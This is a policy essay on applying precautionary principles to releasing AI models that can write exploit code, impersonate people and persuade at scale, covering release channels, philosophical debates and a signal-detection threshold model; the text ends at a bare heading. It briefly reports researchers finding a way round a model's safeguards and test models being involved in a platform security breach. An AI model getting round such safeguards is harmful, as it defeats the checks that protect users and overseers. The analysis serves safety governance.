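# Precaution in releasing AI models that can write code, impersonate people and persuade at scale

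## What it means to release a model, and what these three capabilities can do

Releasing an AI model means making it available to people outside the company that built it. The developer must decide whether, when and in what form to release each new model before seeing how the public will use it. Most people will write software, look things up or draft letters, but a few will try to defraud someone or break into a network. A precautionary developer limits or delays a release because serious harm is possible, without waiting for proof that it will happen. Three capabilities make the decision hard: writing code that attackers can use, passing for a human being, and persuading people in large numbers.

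### One model with many skills

A general-purpose model is a computer program that can do many different tasks, while a narrow one might only play chess or rank search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, which is a layered web of simple calculating units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. In post-training, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. The developer then adds a chat window, filters and perhaps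 web access to make a product, which is called an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such extra parts.

Coding, imitation and persuasion all come from the same training on the same mass of human material, so there is no separate module for any of them that a developer could leave out. Models also gain some skills that nobody trained them for. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its most capable models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect a virus's outer shell, a task it had not explicitly trained them to do. Persuasiveness seems to grow along with a model's other abilities. In a 2025 comparison of 17 models, cited by Bengio and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training computation went with about 1.8 percentage points more effect on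 people's opinions.

Developers can try to keep a skill out of a model by filtering the training data. This works best for a narrow body of knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues note that it may also damage useful abilities. With programming, it is hard to see what to filter, since repairing a security flaw takes about the same understanding as exploiting it. Developers therefore usually leave the skill in and add safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block what looks dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products on the same day, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted.

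### The release channels

A release channel is the form in which a developer makes a model available. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels, from models that never leave the company to models that anyone can download along with their code and data. Five channels are enough to describe the decisions developers faced in 2026: internal use, chosen partners, trusted access, hosted service and open weights. They differ in how much the developer can still see, alter and take back.

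When a model is used only internally, the developer can still log every exchange, retrain the model or switch it off, and outsiders know very little about what goes on. This control depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards and run the model unobserved. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

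The next channel is release to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to organisations that would use it to secure software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A developer that releases a model this way knows who every customer is and can cut any of them off. It can also keep records. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. The developer cannot observe what a partner's staff do with the results afterwards.

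Under trusted access, users apply for access instead of being invited. Those who can show that they are, for instance, professional defenders of computer networks get a model that refuses fewer of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a user who requests working attack code for a published software flaw to check that a repair holds. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive checks instead. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declines to run the attack against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber,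 which only a small set of partners can use, also runs the attack against the live target. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive, without intending it to be much more capable than the ordinary one, and paired it with stronger identity checks and monitoring.

The developer can revoke trusted access for individual users, though it can't see everything they do with the model. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI has warned it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers who have arranged for it to keep no data, or who use a third-party platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is asking and why.

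In a hosted service, anyone who signs up can use the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners run. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), its purpose is to let the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

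Anthropic used those powers within about three weeks of releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. After the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more innocent coding requests, and restored access on 1 July. Nobody could have carried out the government's order for a model that people had already downloaded.

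Withdrawing a hosted model stops only future use. Users keep the code, text and recordings they have already obtained, and some may have used the model's outputs to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as a cheap way for capabilities to spread, even from models whose weights are secret. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that easier access also brings in more users, including more malicious ones. A chat window that anyone can use may well give more people a capability than downloadable weights that need expensive hardware to run, so giving the developer more control over access does not necessarily mean that fewer people will misuse the model.

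With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. People often call such models open-source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies publishing the weights as the only sharp break in the range of release options, because the developer can then no longer update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. The step is irreversible, since a hosting site can take down a file but not the copies people have made. The developer's licence terms still apply, but they are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

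Much of the appeal of open weights to users also comes from the developer's loss of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits that users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their own tasks, and build on something that no provider can change or discontinue.

A developer can also move one model through several channels over time, which is called staged release. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with an early language model, GPT-2, and did something similar in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got the model first and other paying customers were to follow, while users on the free and cheapest plans did not get access. Fried (2026) reported in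 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would have access to its full capabilities. A developer releasing a model therefore chooses both a channel and a date, and can choose differently for different capabilities of the same model.

### Three capabilities and their two uses

All three capabilities are dual use, meaning the same skill can serve both helpful and harmful purposes, though the line between help and harm differs for each.

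Here, code generation means finding flaws in software and writing code that repairs or exploits them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider could exploit to compromise a system, and searching for one takes the same work whether the searcher intends to repair it or exploit it. Google used its AI agent Big Sleep to find a critical vulnerability in a database engine that many systems run on. Bengio and colleagues report that groups linked to nation-states have used AI to analyse published vulnerabilities and write hacking tools. Defenders also write attack code, as the request in OpenAI's example shows, to find out whether a repair works. They differ from attackers in having permission to test the system, which the text of a request seldom proves.

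Impersonation means producing speech, text or video that others take for a particular person, or for some ordinary human when they are dealing with a machine. A model could use old recordings to build a synthetic voice for a patient who is losing the power of speech, so that the patient goes on sounding like themselves. A fraudster can use the same technique with recordings of a company director. Bengio and colleagues refer to documented cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and in which ordinary people sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. The fraudster's use differs from the patient's in whether the owner of the voice has agreed and whether the listener knows what they are hearing, and no one can determine either from the audio alone.

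Persuasion at scale means using model-generated text or conversation to change what large numbers of people believe or do. A health service could run a chatbot that discusses parents' doubts about a vaccine with them, and a government could use a similar chatbot to spread propaganda. Experiments support both possibilities. In a study of 2,190 people summarised by Bengio and colleagues, Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 argue with participants about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues also summarise an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written political propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans.

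Persuasion is the hardest of the three capabilities to sort into good and bad uses. Experts often distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument, from manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, but they disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. A security tester can show a contract as evidence that their work is legitimate, but it is less clear what document would do this for a political campaign's chatbot, or who should check it.

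Because these capabilities are dual use, a filter that stops most attackers will also stop some defenders, who ask for the same things. Anthropic openly accepted this with Fable 5. It tuned the classifiers knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and sent whatever they flagged to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For the time being, it also sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

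### Misuse, and the decision to be made

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended, and from systemic risks such as job losses, which come from the spread of AI across an economy. The categories overlap somewhat. A companion chatbot that makes its users dependent on it is influencing them, but this is not misuse if no one set out to exploit them.

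Accidents and models acting on their own are serious problems, but they are separate from the question of release. The Straits Times reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after two models it was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holding a model back from the public or checking customers' identities does not prevent a breach during testing. Both measures do address misuse directly, because people need access to a model before they can misuse it.

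When choosing a release channel and date for a model with all three capabilities, the developer would like to know who will misuse it, how skilled they are, and how much damage they will do. Zhang finds that risk assessments before release routinely leave assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, so it is often unclear whether a test concerns an amateur or a state agency. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

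Experience with earlier models is of limited help. Victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so nobody has good figures for how common it is. Cyberattacks have increased in speed and scale, but Bengio and colleagues could not say how much of the increase was due to AI rather than better detection or other factors. They call this an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may do harm by acting too early and may leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive proof. Developers are in much the same position, but when they act early, they keep a useful model from patients, programmers and health services who would have used it well.

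## The precautionary principle and its versions

The precautionary principle grew out of the experience of environmental regulators, who had to choose between acting too early and waiting too long well before AI developers did. Its basic idea is that people should guard against a serious harm even when nobody has proved it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what the principle's supporters wanted to avoid. Regulators discounted the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

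West German officials made the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy in the 1970s, and it has since spread through treaties and national laws, but it has no agreed wording. The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes more than twenty definitions and ranks three of them by stringency as weak, strong and super-strong. None of the three was written with software in mind, so applying them to an AI model means reading "damage" to include more than environmental damage.

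### From Rio to proof of no harm

The weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for putting off cost-effective measures. They can still do nothing for other reasons, such as expense. The principle does not assign the burden of proof, so any rule a country already has about that stays in place.

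The strong version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the result as the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*. The participants wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment. They did not require the damage to be serious or permanent, and they did not mention cost. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. They also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected and considers every alternative, including not going ahead.

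The statement doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Some critics have taken it to require absolute certainty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common misconception. On the more usual reading, the company has to meet some set standard of proof to show that its product is safe. Previously, its opponents had to meet one to show that it was harmful.

The super-strong version demands certainty. Kaivanto takes it from a 2002 text by Blackwelder, which says that decision-makers faced with an uncertain risk of significant damage should stop the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, that is a standard of 100%, higher than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The United Nations came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which said that activities should not proceed when their potential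 adverse effects "are not fully understood" (quoted in Sunstein 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

Sandin (1999) and Manson (2002) found that such wordings all combine a level of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. Randall (2011) wrote this as a formula with three blanks: when the evidence for a threat is stronger than E, and the threat is worse than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Someone who invokes the precautionary principle without filling in these blanks has not yet recommended any action. In the Rio version, T is high, E is somewhere short of full certainty, and R covers only measures that are worth their cost. The Wingspread participants lowered T to any harm at all and left R open. In Blackwelder's version, T is significant damage, E is almost nothing, and R is a ban. As Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Sandin added a fourth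 variable: whether the remedy is compulsory or merely allowed.

### Three verdicts on one model

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes code to exploit them. In the company's tests, the model has broken into practice networks. Nobody knows how many criminals would use it, or how long its refusals and filters would stop them.

Under the Rio version, the company could not wait until someone had been hacked before adopting safeguards. It would have to take the affordable measures now, such as monitoring, refusal training and perhaps giving defenders the model a few weeks before everyone else. It could then offer the model as a hosted service. Open weights are a harder case because the damage might be both serious and irreversible. But the Rio wording only calls for cost-effective measures, and people who rely on open weights would argue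 that withholding them is expensive.

Under the Wingspread version, a company may not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. It might be able to show this for release to a few dozen vetted partners, and later for a hosted service whose filters have withstood determined attempts to bypass them. It would struggle to show this for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. Hospitals, software maintainers and others at risk of being hacked would also have a say in the decision.

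Under the super-strong version, the company could never release the model through any channel, because no test can show that nobody on a partner's staff will ever misuse it. Krueger's point that existing tests cannot show an AI system to be safe would be enough to rule out release. The same standard would also have prevented the sale of textbooks on network security.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that the strong version cannot guide anyone, because it rules out every choice. The argument has four premises.

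The precautionary principle forbids any action that creates a risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence for the risk is speculative and avoiding the risk would cost a lot.

Premise 2: Restricting an activity also creates risks of this kind, because people lose whatever protection the activity gave them or turn to something worse.

Premise 3: Doing nothing creates such risks as well, and so does every step between doing nothing and a ban.

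Premise 4: A decision-maker has to choose one of these options.

Conclusion: The principle forbids whatever the decision-maker chooses, and so is no help in choosing.

In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, Sunstein writes that the trouble with the principle is that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", not that it is wrong.

This argument applies to the flaw-finding model. If the company releases it, a ransomware gang may find a flaw in a hospital's records system before the hospital repairs it. If the company withholds it, the hospital's security staff lack the tool that would have found the flaw, and a gang working by hand or with another model may find it first. Trusted access would help the hospital but perhaps not a small clinic that has no security team to vet, and a dishonest employee of an approved firm could still pass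 on attack code. Each option exposes some patients to a plausible risk, so premise 1 forbids all of them.

People still feel that the principle gives guidance, and Sunstein's explanation is that they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. They tend to see nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable some of them are, and overlook the effects a restriction has elsewhere. This seems a fair description of how a release decision might go wrong. An attack carried out with a company's model makes the news with the company's name attached, while nobody can identify the attack that a withheld model would have prevented.

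Bias can also favour release. The University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped observes that opponents of regulation often give more weight to what is immediately visible, such as the profit from selling an AI product now, than to a distant or hypothetical harm. A developer with paying customers waiting is at least as exposed to this bias as to those Sunstein lists.

Sunstein makes the opposite complaint about the weak version, that it is true but trivial, since no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel calls the two complaints together the dilemma objection, that the principle is either empty or incoherent. The charge of emptiness is easier to answer, because people with something to lose have repeatedly cited the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation. Steel therefore treats the weak version as a rule for choosing decision rules, which excludes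 any that delay action when the science is uncertain. A company would break it if its policy were to add safeguards only after measuring how many extra attacks a model causes, because nobody can measure that before release.

### Some replies that fall short

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall answers the charge of incoherence by arguing that Sunstein attacks a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. There is some historical support for this. Steel reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that often nobody had regulated anything, and that the regulations that did exist were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that regulators have more often been too slow than too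 quick. It applies only partly to a model that finds software flaws, because a hospital might rely on such a model to protect its systems, and nobody relied on saccharin for protection.

Another common reply is to count only risks that meet a minimum level of evidence, which excludes far-fetched ones. Steel rejects this reply because the harm done by a precaution may also meet that minimum. For the coding model, the danger of leaving flaws unrepaired is no more far-fetched than the danger of attackers finding them.

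Sandin suggested that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. A company that called withholding a model "precautionary with respect to attackers" would be leaving out the harm to defenders.

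Other philosophers appeal to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Steel objects that passing a regulation is itself an act, so a government that passes one does any harm that results. That objection has less force against a developer, because a company that withholds its own model is refraining from an act. It may reasonably feel more responsible for the attacks it enables than for those it fails to prevent. The distinction is less clear once people depend on the model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it took away something its customers were already using. The distinction would also probably matter little to the hospital's patients if an omission harmed them.

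### Gardiner's limited principle

Gardiner (2006) asks when it makes sense to consider only the worst case, rather than applying precaution to every risk. The decision rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, not their probabilities.

Maximin is too cautious to use as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and would do so even if the second option were 99% likely to yield 15.

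A rival rule, minimax regret, takes account of missed benefits. The regret of an outcome is the gap between it and the best result that any option would have given in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Hansson (1997) used the example of a dying lake to show that the two rules can conflict. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail, and in every case it harms animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin recommends leaving it alone. The largest regret from treating the lake is 5, when the treatment harms animals to no purpose. The largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, the difference between losing the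 lake (−12) and saving it with harm to the animals (−5), so minimax regret recommends treatment. Each rule has supporters who regard it as the proper form of precaution. A developer who used minimax regret would give some weight to the benefits that defenders miss when a model is withheld.

Gardiner keeps maximin but restricts it. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) retells Gardiner's opening example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Almost anyone would choose B. Gardiner explains why with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little for gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic,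 which, according to Hopster, the philosopher Shue has called an "anti-paranoia requirement".

Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were both good candidates for the precautionary principle. Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful about declaring that a new technology qualifies.

Writers who apply this reasoning to AI are often concerned with disasters larger than misuse. Lawfare has called AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy, on the grounds that it carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from a principle much like Rio's that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but the three capabilities in this report threaten smaller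 and more varied harms and meet Gardiner's conditions less clearly.

A model that finds software flaws meets most of the conditions in Gardiner's rule. The threat is realistic, since groups linked to nation-states already use AI to write hacking tools, and nobody has reliable odds for a major attack. Almost everyone would find it unacceptable for an attack to shut down hospitals across a country. But defenders care a great deal about finding flaws before attackers do, so withholding the model would sacrifice something important. Withholding it also wouldn't guarantee a tolerable outcome, because attackers can still get into hospitals through flaws the model would have found. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't justify keeping the model from everybody.

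Gardiner's version of the principle works better for the narrower choice between publishing the weights and giving the model only to vetted defenders. Restricting the model to defenders is the cautious option, and it keeps much of the security benefit. It mainly gives up the privacy and freedom to adapt the model that come with open weights, and access for people outside the vetted group. Someone who cares little about those things compared with a national hospital shutdown could follow Gardiner and withhold the weights. A researcher or small firm that depends on them might well disagree.

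Impersonation can ruin a family or a firm, but the harm is usually not catastrophic enough to justify ignoring all the benefits, as maximin does. A forged order from a head of government during a military crisis might be, though this is a much rarer use of the same skill. Criminals already commit fraud with cloned voices, and someone could estimate how often if victims reported it better. A patient who is losing the power of speech also cares a lot about having access to voice cloning. Ordinary weighing of costs and benefits therefore suits most of these cases better than maximin.

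*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) differs from Gardiner on why bad outcomes deserve special attention. It bases the precautionary principle on avoiding risk, not on a dislike of unknown odds. On this view, a developer could give extra weight to the worst frauds even if it had good statistics about them.

With persuasion, the doubtful condition is that the feared outcome be realistic. Experiments have shown that models can change people's opinions, but not that anyone could use a model to take control of a country's politics, where voters also hear from newspapers, friends and the other side's chatbots. It would be unacceptable for a democracy to lose the ability to govern itself in this way, and nobody can estimate the probability. Whether to apply maximin then depends on whether the scenario is realistic enough to count, and Gardiner offers no measure of that. As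 for the benefits, many people would happily do without campaign chatbots, but fewer would give up a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines, and the same model can run both.

Sunstein objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy. People should of course pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. But removing the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing, in Sunstein's words, "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Steel adds that several decision rules agree in the easy cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and rejects the idea that any single rule could capture what careful people do. These criticisms seem right about the decision to release a coding model at all, but they are less persuasive about open weights, where reasonable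 people disagree over how much the cautious option gives up.

### Steel's proportionality

Steel tries to answer the dilemma objection without confining precaution to easy cases. A decision-maker can still adjust the levels of harm and evidence and the remedy, but only within two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. The decision-maker starts with a safety target, counts failure to meet it as the harm, and then finds the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent recommendation.

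For the flaw-finding model, the target might be that the company's decision should not lead to a successful attack on hospitals or power stations. Suppose the company starts with a very low standard of evidence and rules out any option that has a plausible route to such an attack. That excludes open weights and a hosted service. It also excludes withholding the model, since unrepaired flaws could lead to the same attacks, and trusted access, since an approved user might leak something. This is the same paralysis Sunstein describes, and under Steel's method it is a sign that the standard is too low.

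The company then raises the standard and counts only routes supported by some direct evidence from tests or past incidents. Perhaps its testers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy within a day, attackers are already exploiting flaws of the kind the model would find, and earlier trusted-access programmes have had no serious leaks. On those facts the principle recommends against open weights and against complete withholding, but not against trusted access. If a filtered hosted service also passed and deprived fewer people of the model, it would be the better choice on grounds of efficiency. The company could not justify withholding the model indefinitely by asking for more research, because Steel's rule against letting uncertainty block action also applies to protecting hospitals.

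The method allows the answer to depend on the facts, which neither a ban nor a blanket permission does. It is also open to abuse, because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to exaggerate the dangers of withholding it and holds much of the evidence. The company can also change the result by choosing a narrow target, such as counting attacks on hospitals but not thefts from their patients.

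Of the other two capabilities, the method works well for voice cloning but is difficult to apply to persuasion. For voice cloning, a developer might require proof that the owner of the voice has agreed. This inconveniences some honest users, but it is hard to see how it could cause as much fraud as it prevents, so the precaution is consistent and places a fairly small burden on users. For persuasion, it is hard even to define the harm to be prevented, because people who cannot agree on the difference between persuading voters and manipulating them will not agree on what counts as a failure to protect them.

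### The innovation principle

Opponents of precaution have a principle of their own. From 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of industrial companies, promoted an "innovation principle", under which European Union institutions considering a regulation should fully assess and address its effect on innovation. Kaivanto notes that some critics regard this as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), of the US-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, went further on AI. They urged policymakers to reject the precautionary principle altogether, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. They drew on Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless there is a compelling case that an invention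 will seriously harm society, and that they can deal with any problems as they develop.

The strongest argument against precaution is that people learn what a general-purpose model is good or bad for by using it. Nobody can list all of its uses and harms in advance, so holding it back mostly postpones the discovery. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell prefers rules for particular uses to general rules for the technology. Other critics point out that many inventions that made life safer came from trial and error, and that the trials put participants at risk.

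The drug industry is the usual counter-example. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes how American drug companies must test a new medicine in laboratories and then on people under supervision before selling it, and must keep watching for harm afterwards. But a coding model is harder to test this way because it has many uses, whereas a medicine can be tested against a particular illness. A trial with a few hundred programmers would reveal little about what a determined criminal could do with the model. A supporter of permissionless innovation might add that withholding a model also harms people who never learn what they missed, such as a patient losing their speech who could have kept their own voice through voice cloning.

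All this makes a good case against long delays for a hosted service, where a company can deal with problems as they develop. Anthropic did so with Fable 5. The case is much weaker for open weights, because the company cannot repair copies that other people hold. The contrast between speculative harms and concrete benefits is also less clear than Castro and McLaughlin suggest. Fraud with cloned voices is already happening, and many of the benefits companies promise for their next model are still forecasts.

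Kaivanto describes Castro and McLaughlin's position as a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle, since each gives one kind of loss absolute priority over the other. The weak forms of the innovation and precautionary principles are compatible. On a modest reading, the innovation principle only requires regulators to count what society loses when they block something useful, and the Rio version of the precautionary principle already limits precautions to those that are worth their cost. A developer who accepted both would have to consider mistaken release (of a model that turns out to do serious net harm) and mistaken withholding (of one that would have done more good than harm). Kaivanto builds a formal model on the ratio between the expected costs of these two mistakes.

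Two directors of the same company could accept both weak principles and still vote differently on releasing the flaw-finding model, if one thought a month of unrepaired flaws in hospital systems was worse than a month of easier attacks on those systems and the other disagreed.

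## Setting a threshold by weighing two kinds of error

The two directors could still agree on a method for turning their opinions into a decision. Kaivanto takes one from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise. Because the developer's test is unreliable, it risks releasing a harmful model or withholding a harmless one. With a given test, it can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. It therefore has to decide how many harmless models it would withhold to stop one harmful one.

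### A noisy score and a cutoff

Suppose the developer combines its test results into a single danger score. A model counts as harmful here if releasing it through a particular channel would do more harm than good. Harmful models tend to score higher, but some score low, and some harmless ones score high. Kaivanto assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same spread. The separation, d, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The larger it is, the better the test distinguishes harmful models from harmless ones. At a separation of 1, a randomly chosen harmful model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time. At 2 this rises to 92%, and at 0 the test is no better than a coin toss.

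The developer withholds every model that scores above a cutoff, c, and releases the rest. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is the one that satisfies this condition:

f₁(c) / f₀(c) = (P₀ / P₁) × (W₀ − R₀) / (R₁ − W₁)

The subscript 1 stands for a harmful model and 0 for a harmless one.

- f₁(c) and f₀(c) are the heights of the two bell curves at the cutoff. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a harmful model is to get that score than a harmless one.
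- P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities, before the test, that the model is harmful or harmless.
- W₁ and W₀ are the costs of withholding a harmful or a harmless model.
- R₁ and R₀ are the costs of releasing a harmful or a harmless model.

So W₀ − R₀ is what mistaken withholding costs over and above the right decision, and R₁ − W₁ is the same for mistaken release. With bell curves, the condition gives a formula for the cutoff, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

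c = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(P₀ / P₁) × (W₀ − R₀) / (R₁ − W₁)]

If the model is as likely to be harmful as harmless and the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The cutoff falls as harm becomes more likely or a mistaken release becomes worse.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability of harm is 10%, a mistaken release is 20 times as bad as a mistaken withholding, and correct decisions have no downside. Then P₁ is 0.1, P₀ is 0.9, R₁ is 20, W₀ is 1, and the other two values are 0. The right-hand side of the condition is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and its logarithm is about −0.80.

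With a separation of 1, the cutoff is 0.5 − 0.80 = −0.30. That is below the average score of a harmless model, so the developer withholds 62% of harmless models and 90% of harmful ones. With a separation of 2, the cutoff is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and the developer withholds 92% of harmful models and only 27% of harmless ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be harmful. With the weaker test, a developer would release about 10 of those and withhold about 556 harmless models. With the better test, it would release 8 and withhold 247. The better test lets through almost as many harmful models but withholds about 300 fewer harmless ones. If mistakenly withholding a model counts as a loss of 1 unit and releasing a harmful one as a loss of 20, the average loss per model falls from 0.75 to 0.41. Withholding everything would give an average loss of 0.90, and releasing everything would give 2. A developer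 that thinks caution holds back too many harmless models therefore has good reason to improve its tests before it argues for a looser cutoff.

Scientists often use a fixed threshold instead, accepting a finding only if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. A developer that copied them would withhold a model only if fewer than 5% of harmless models scored as high. With the weaker test, it would release 74% of harmful models, and the total losses from both kinds of error would be about twice those at the best cutoff. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) argues that the 5% convention suits policy badly because it ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does, and that the precautionary principle makes up for this defect.

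Even correct decisions usually involve some loss. Kaivanto counts the dangers that a precaution creates as part of the loss from withholding, which partly answers Sunstein's complaint that precaution forbids everything. Suppose that withholding a flaw-finding model leaves holes in hospital software, adding 2 units of loss whether or not the model is harmful. W₀ rises to 3 and W₁ to 2, so the right-hand side becomes 9 × 3/18 = 1.5. With a separation of 1, the cutoff rises to about 0.91, and the developer withholds only 54% of harmful models and 18% of harmless ones. The extra 2 units matter, though they are small beside 20, because hospitals bear them every time the developer withholds a model, and nine models in ten are harmless.

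### When the test makes no difference

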